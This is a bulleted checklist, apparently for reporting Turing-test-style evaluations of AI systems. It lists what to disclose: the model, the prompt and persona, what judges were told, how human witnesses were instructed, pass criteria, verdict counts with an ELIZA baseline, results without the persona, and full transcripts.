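- the exact model and the full prompt, including who wrote it, how many others they tried and how they chose it;
- what judges knew about the persona, when they learned it, and what the organisers told them about the humans and machines;
- who the human witnesses were, whether they shared or played the persona, and what instructions and rewards they received;
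- the format, the time limit, the question judges had to answer and the pass mark, all fixed before the test;
- the number of "human", "machine" and "unsure" verdicts for every kind of witness, including real people and a weak program such as ELIZA;
- results for the same system without the persona, with margins of error, sensitivity and the criterion where the format allows;
- how often machines and humans gave wrong answers and how often they evaded questions;
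- all the transcripts, including those in which the judge identified the machine, with personal details removed.
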